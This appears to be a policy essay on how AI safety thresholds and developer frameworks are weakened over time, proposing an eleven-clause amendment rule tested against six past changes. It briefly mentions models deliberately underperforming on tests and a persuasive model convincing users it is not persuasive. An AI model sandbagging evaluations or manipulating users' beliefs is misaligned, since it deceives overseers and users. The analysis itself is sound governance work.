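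Because the department can only advise, developers cannot get a looser threshold by lobbying it alone. But an outdated threshold stays in force if legislators do nothing, and they can ignore a technical report with little political risk. One remedy would be to let a recommendation that tightens a definition take effect after six months unless the legislature rejects it, while still requiring a legislative vote to loosen one.

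SB 53 already has one asymmetric power of this kind. A state office may accept compliance with a federal rule on reporting safety incidents in place of California's, but only if the federal rule is substantially equivalent or stricter. If the federal rule later falls below that standard, the office must withdraw its acceptance.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York legislators loosened the RAISE Act before it took effect. The version they passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to replace much of the text with rules modelled on California's. The amended act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

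New York's act has the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's SB 53, and the same duty to publish and justify material changes to a framework. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The act also sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can make rules. New York has therefore delegated more authority than California, and developers will have more reason to lobby that office.

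New York and California now have similar laws, which makes compliance cheaper and gives each state some protection if the other repeals its law. But the laws share a weakness, because neither covers models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

### One company, two frameworks

Anthropic and OpenAI each keep a document for their legal duties that is separate from their voluntary policies. Anthropic's is the Frontier Compliance Framework, and OpenAI's is the Frontier Governance Framework. This separation might allow a company to change its voluntary policy without giving the justification that California requires.

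SB 53 can be read either way on whether a developer must justify changes to its voluntary safety policy. The law defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". Anthropic's voluntary policy fits this description well, which suggests that the duty to justify changes covers it too. But the law requires a developer to publish *a* framework and to justify changes to *its* framework, in the singular. A company can therefore argue that it has named the document that meets the requirement and that everything else it publishes is voluntary. The company's reading is probably stronger, because the other would make almost any internal safety manual part of the legal framework.

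If so, keeping its voluntary policy separate from its legal framework lets a company change the policy with no legal duty to explain why. For example, Anthropic had no such duty when it dropped radiological and nuclear risks from its voluntary policy in February 2026. SB 53 counts help with such weapons as a catastrophic risk, so Anthropic's legal framework has to cover it, and removing it from that framework would have required at least a published justification.

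SB 53 also restricts what Anthropic can say about its voluntary policy. It prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements, anywhere, about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Anthropic may change the policy without giving reasons, but it may not claim to follow the policy while ignoring it.

There is a good argument for keeping a developer's legal framework separate from its voluntary policies. A developer can be fined for breaking its legal framework, so if every voluntary promise became part of that framework, cautious lawyers would remove the ambitious ones. Legislators could keep the documents separate and still close the gap by requiring developers to justify material changes to any published policy that sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, as well as to the framework. The state would fine them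 only for breaking the framework.

### Two ways to lose a threshold

In October 2023, President Joe Biden issued an order that set the first American reporting threshold for AI models. It required developers to report to the federal government on models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, or more than 10^23 for models that learned mainly from biological sequences. The order allowed the Secretary of Commerce to update these numbers as the technology changed. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term.

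The order had a sensible way to correct its thresholds but almost no protection against repeal, since one president can revoke another's order with a signature. The Department of Commerce proposed a detailed reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it when Trump took office. A finished rule might have lasted longer, because an agency normally has to publish a proposal and invite comments before it repeals one. A statute would have been safer still, because Trump would have needed Congress to repeal it.

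A threshold can also stay in force but gradually stop applying to the models it was meant for. In December 2026, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released that year were trained with under 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. If Kaplan counted operations as California does, those models are not frontier models under SB 53. Anthropic would still need a framework as long as it has trained at least one larger model, but the law would not require it to publish a risk assessment when it releases the smaller ones or to report safety incidents that involve them. Anthropic publishes such assessments anyway, but other developers might not.

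If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, matching a model that took 10^26 operations to train in 2023 would take about 3.7 × 10^24 in 2026 (10^26 / 27), which is below both the European and American thresholds. Setting the threshold ten times lower, as the EU did, delays the problem by only about two years. If the Commission had raised its threshold tenfold, most of the Claude models of 2026 would also have lost the presumption of systemic risk.

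Drift is also much harder to notice than repeal. The federal reporting threshold was publicly revoked on 20 January 2025. California's threshold reads the same as it did when Newsom signed it. Kaplan added that public estimates of the computing power behind Claude models have typically been too high, so outsiders who relied on them would have thought the law covered more models than it did.

Legislators could make the compute threshold fall automatically, but if it fell by a factor of three each year, a threshold of 10^26 operations would drop to about 4 × 10^23 after five years and cover many models that pose little danger. The revenue condition in SB 53 would spare only small firms most of the burden. The EU's approach is better because regulators can add a model based on its capabilities, however little computing power was used to train it. This still depends on the Commission finding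 out about the model in time and being willing to use its authority.

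## A model amendment rule tested on past changes

Neither California nor the EU requires a developer to get an outsider's agreement before it loosens its own safety framework, so a company that wants a stricter amendment rule has to write one itself. Eleven short clauses are enough, and several can come from existing proposals.

### What others have proposed

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), one of the first guides to writing a safety framework, asked developers to prevent rushed or opaque changes to their frameworks.

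The EU's Code of Practice, which providers of the most capable models can follow as a way to comply with the AI Act, is more specific. Under the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the relevant part, a framework must describe how the company updates it and how an update becomes final. Each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog that explains how and why the text changed. The company must reassess the framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to doubt that the framework is adequate. It must also give the EU's AI Office unredacted access to an update within five business days of confirming it. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) turns these duties into a template that developers can copy.

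Researchers want changelogs because they have seen commitments weaken without them. For example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that xAI had introduced discretionary wording in several places. Without a stated reason, outsiders could not tell whether a company had learned something or just lowered its standards.

Changelogs also leave a lot out. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of the developers' frameworks and found 392 material changes for which the developer had published some account of the revision. In 64% of these cases, a reader could not have learned from the account what had changed and in which direction. In 30%, the account did not mention the change even in general terms. Three quarters of the existing commitments that changed became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document, and developers were less open about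 these than about the ones they strengthened. The exact figures are uncertain because Anthropic's Claude models helped with the coding and no second person checked it independently.

Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and its direction. One example in the study shows why the direction matters. Google DeepMind removed the figure "2x" and the baseline years 2020–2024 from a threshold for faster AI research, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

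These proposals are mainly about disclosure. A company could disclose all its changes even if every one were a loosening. The draft rule keeps Zhu's list and the Code's duty to explain why the text changed. It also requires that someone outside the company decide whether each change is a tightening or a loosening, that outsiders learn of a loosening before it takes effect, and that the company get consent for it.

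### The draft

The rule covers thresholds, the safeguards they trigger, definitions, footnotes, test methods and official interpretations. It applies whether or not the company gives the new text a new version number. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer had replaced a file under the same label or address, two of them with material changes. The trustees are a separate body whose members own no shares in the company. They choose the reviewer, an outside organisation that the company pays a fixed fee.

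| Clause | Text | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | The reviewer applies the old and new wording to real and hypothetical models. A change is a loosening if the company would have to do less in any of these cases, or if the reviewer cannot tell. The reviewer separates the loosenings in a package from the rest. | Companies have a reason to call a loosening a clarification |
| Tightening | A simple majority of the board can tighten anything at once. | Waiting would prolong the danger |
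| Consent | A loosening needs a majority of the board and a majority of the trustees. | Directors may all be under the same pressure |
| Notice | The board votes at least 30 days before a loosening takes effect and again at the end. The trustees vote last. | Critics get time to find errors, and an imminent release has less influence |
| Reasons | When the notice period starts, the company publishes each change with its direction, the evidence, the likely harm, any dissent, and what the company will save. | Outsiders can check the case in time to object |
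| Evidence | The reviewer reports how much loosening the evidence supports, and the trustees may not approve more. Criteria or guidance that the company has rewritten do not count as evidence. | A good reason for a small change can otherwise justify a large one |
| Baseline | The reviewer judges the total loss since the original text as well as the loss since the last version. Moving the baseline counts as a loosening. | Small steps add up |
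| Repeats | A rejected loosening can return only with evidence that is new to the trustees. | Management needs to win only once |
| Near a threshold | Nobody may loosen a threshold that a current or coming model has at least a 10% chance of crossing, in an outside evaluator's estimate. A change may still apply to models whose training has not begun. | The temptation is strongest just before a crossing |
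| Emergency | If the reviewer agrees, the company may relax a safeguard for one named use for 30 days. Renewal needs the full procedure. | Some harms from strict rules are urgent |
| Self-protection | The same procedure applies to changes in this rule, and to suspending, replacing or withdrawing the policy. | A simple majority could otherwise repeal the rule first |

A loosening would take about 40 days if the reviewer needed a week or so to classify it. The reviewer could study the evidence during the notice period, since Anthropic already asks outside reviewers of its Risk Reports to comment within 30 days.

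Anthropic's policy also has sensible tests of a reviewer's independence, which the draft could borrow. The reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic. The individual reviewers and their superiors must have neither a financial interest in the company nor a close personal relationship with anyone there. Under another test, a reviewer's revenue, reputation and success should not depend "entirely" on continued work with Anthropic and similar companies. This is too weak, because an organisation that earned 90% of its income from AI developers could qualify. Capping that share at, say, 20% would be safer, although few organisations with the right expertise might meet the limit today.

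If a company has already loosened its policy, the trustees should choose the baseline for each threshold from all the published versions, rather than automatically using the current text. Otherwise, the company could weaken its thresholds in December, adopt the rule in January and protect the weaker version.

The self-protection clause would catch changes that are easy to overlook. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, Anthropic promised in its 2024 amendment rule to publish a new version before any changes took effect. The current rule also allows publication on the effective date. The difference may be only a day, but the change removed the only guarantee of advance notice, and the board could approve it like any other edit.

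### A regulator's version

A regulator could apply most of these clauses to every developer, and it would appoint the reviewers, so no reviewer would depend on a developer for the next contract. Developers would have to submit any loosening before the notice period began, and the regulator could block it. This would not take a large staff, since Zhu counted nineteen labelled revisions by the twelve developers in about three years, and the AI Office already receives the full text of the frameworks of companies that follow the Code. The regulator could also fine a company for ignoring the rule, and no company could escape the rule by withdrawing its policy.

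The ban on changing a threshold while a model is close to it would not work for a threshold set in law. With a dozen developers, some model is nearly always close to the threshold, so the ban could block changes permanently. The regulator could instead apply a looser threshold only to models whose training begins after the change.

This would still allow a regulator to raise a threshold that covers too many models. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed its duties would apply to about 5 to 15 providers, but they warned that the EU's computing threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years. If it did, that would be good evidence for raising it, as long as the regulator could still add dangerous models that fell below the new figure.

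The same experts recommended updating the Code regularly, such as every two years, with immediate emergency updates in very rare cases. Unlike their proposal, the draft makes every emergency loosening expire.

### OpenAI's removal of persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, tracked four kinds of risk, including persuasion. A model would have been rated Critical in this category if it could write content that persuaded almost anyone to act against their natural interest. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. It also left persuasion out of the new "research categories", which covered risks it wanted to study further, such as models that deliberately underperform on tests.

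OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit these criteria and that it would handle the risk through its rules for how models behave, its limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

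Fortune (2025) quoted a critic who wondered whether OpenAI was just seeking revenue. It also quoted an outside AI safety researcher who found the change reasonable because persuasion is hard to test before release and is a vaguer risk than a weapons attack. The researcher's point about testing is the better argument for the change because it does not depend on what OpenAI would save.

The weakest part of OpenAI's case for demoting persuasion is the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepts the purpose of this requirement, since people can often deal with a slow and reversible harm after it starts. But people persuaded by a model may not want to reverse the harm, and a very persuasive model could convince its users that it is not persuasive. thezvi did not object to the same update's demotion of nuclear and radiological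 risks, which at least stayed on the research list.

Other organisations have since decided that they can define a threshold for this risk. Google DeepMind (2025) added one in September 2025 for models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes situations. The EU's Code includes harmful manipulation among the four risks that every signatory must assess, and OpenAI's own legal-compliance framework now has a risk tier for it. This weakens the argument that persuasion is too vague to track, although it doesn't prove that persuasive models will cause a catastrophe, and companies may define a tier mainly because a regulator expects one.

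### Six past changes

The verdicts below assume that the draft rule was in force at the time of each change and that the trustees were competent. The verdict on the EU Omnibus uses the regulator's version of the rule, with Parliament and the Council as the consenting bodies.

| Change | Result under the draft | Deciding clause |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's longer testing interval, October 2024 | Failed at first | Evidence |
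| OpenAI's removal of persuasion, April 2025 | Failed | Evidence |
| Anthropic's insider exclusion, May 2025 | Failed for Claude Opus 4, possible for later models | Near a threshold |
| Anthropic's version 3.0, February 2026 | New reports and safety goals passed at once, but removing the lower research threshold and the promise to pause failed | Direction, then Near a threshold and Evidence |
| Anthropic's redefined research threshold, July 2026 | Failed for the August report | Near a threshold |
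| EU Omnibus, July 2026 | Ban on sexual deepfakes passed at once, high-risk rules postponed only after a delay | Direction, then Reasons |

The draft rule would probably have blocked a sensible correction in the first case. Anthropic's evidence for doubling the testing interval was its experience with rushed tests and one deadline missed by three days. A reviewer might have accepted a few extra weeks on that basis, but probably not three extra months. Yet six months now looks reasonable. METR's 2025 template suggests a full assessment of a developer's most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. Anthropic could have returned with proof that longer rounds of testing found more, but collecting it might have taken another six months of rushed tests. Allowing the longer interval for a trial period with an expiry date would have been better than refusing it.

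OpenAI removed the persuasion category by applying criteria it introduced in the same update. Under the draft rule, rewritten criteria do not count as evidence, for the same reason that American water law does not let a polluter rely on revised guidance. The difficulty of testing might have justified a smaller change, such as moving persuasion to the research list.

Anthropic excluded more insiders from its new security standard eight days before activating it, so the draft rule's bar clearly applies. The company could have strengthened its defences or delayed the release instead. If it was right that insiders added little to the danger, the draft rule would have imposed a real burden for a small benefit.

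Version 3.0 was the most complicated package. Zhu counted 86 material changes in it, 56 of which removed, weakened or relocated a commitment. Anthropic's account did not fully identify 58 of the 86. Under the model rule, Anthropic would have had to list every change and give reasons for each loosening, including the removal of nuclear and radiological risks. Examining 56 loosenings in 30 days would be difficult, so the reviewer should be able to group related ones or extend the notice period.

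Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because careless rivals might take the lead. It concedes in its policy that "this situation has not yet arisen", so the reviewer could not have found that the evidence already supported the change.

This case exposes a flaw in the draft. February would have been too early to change the rule, but if careless rivals took the lead later, Anthropic would probably have a model close to a threshold by then, and the bar would block the change. The bar should therefore not stop a developer from using an exception already in the text, such as the 2024 competitor clause. The developer would still need the trustees' consent and would have to show that the rival's model was available and poorly protected.

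Estimates of Anthropic's pace in July 2026 were just below the threshold, so an outside evaluator would have put the chance of Anthropic crossing it above 10%. Anthropic could have adopted the narrower definition for models it had not begun to train, and any part of the new text that made the threshold easier to reach could have taken effect immediately.

The Omnibus does best because both consenting bodies voted for it, and the Commission had published its proposal eight months before the new law took effect. The main gap is that the published reasons did not include an estimate of the harm from sixteen more months without the high-risk rules. Late technical standards are good evidence for some delay, but not for keeping a product first sold during those months exempt until its design changes significantly. That exemption would need its own justification. If the Commission had needed until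 after 2 August to supply one, the rules would have started to apply before the standards were ready.

Only one of the six changes mostly passed, partly because the list consists of disputed cases. Zhu also counted 173 new commitments across the study's twelve revisions, and a board could presumably have adopted most of them immediately. But most changes to *existing* commitments were loosenings, so companies would go through the full procedure often. They would need to budget for the reviewer's time and start early.

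### Where the draft is weak

The trustees' consent adds little protection if they usually follow management. In the earlier example, a weak proposal passed a simple-majority vote of seven directors 71% of the time. About 36% of weak proposals would pass both bodies if the trustees independently rejected half of them, and 64% would if the trustees rejected one in ten. Trustees who read only the company's papers will tend to agree with the company, so they need independent technical advice. The company should also publish how each trustee voted.

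The reviewer has even more influence in some ways, because the trustees cannot approve more than the reviewer supports. An overcautious reviewer could block good corrections for years, and a compliant one could classify a loosening as a tightening so that it never reaches the trustees. The trustees should therefore be able to ask for a second opinion on any classification and to replace the reviewer. Letting them overrule the reviewer's limit would prevent some bad refusals, but management would then put more pressure on them to do so.

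A company can also abandon the whole policy. The self-protection clause forbids this without the trustees' consent, but it would probably bind a later board only if it were in the company's charter or an enforceable contract. Even then, the board could keep the policy and stop funding the people who carry it out. The many failures in the table make this risk more serious, because executives who have most of their proposals rejected may decide the policy is not worth having.

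Rivals without such a rule can change their thresholds immediately. A 40-day wait is tolerable for most corrections, but the ban on changes near a threshold could delay a company by several months while a competitor releases a similar model. The draft also protects only what a company has already promised. A developer with strict, precise thresholds would give up much more freedom by adopting it than one with vague thresholds, so careful developers have the least commercial reason to adopt it first. A regulator could remove most of this disadvantage between companies in the same market by imposing the rule, but only if it also set a minimum standard for the thresholds.
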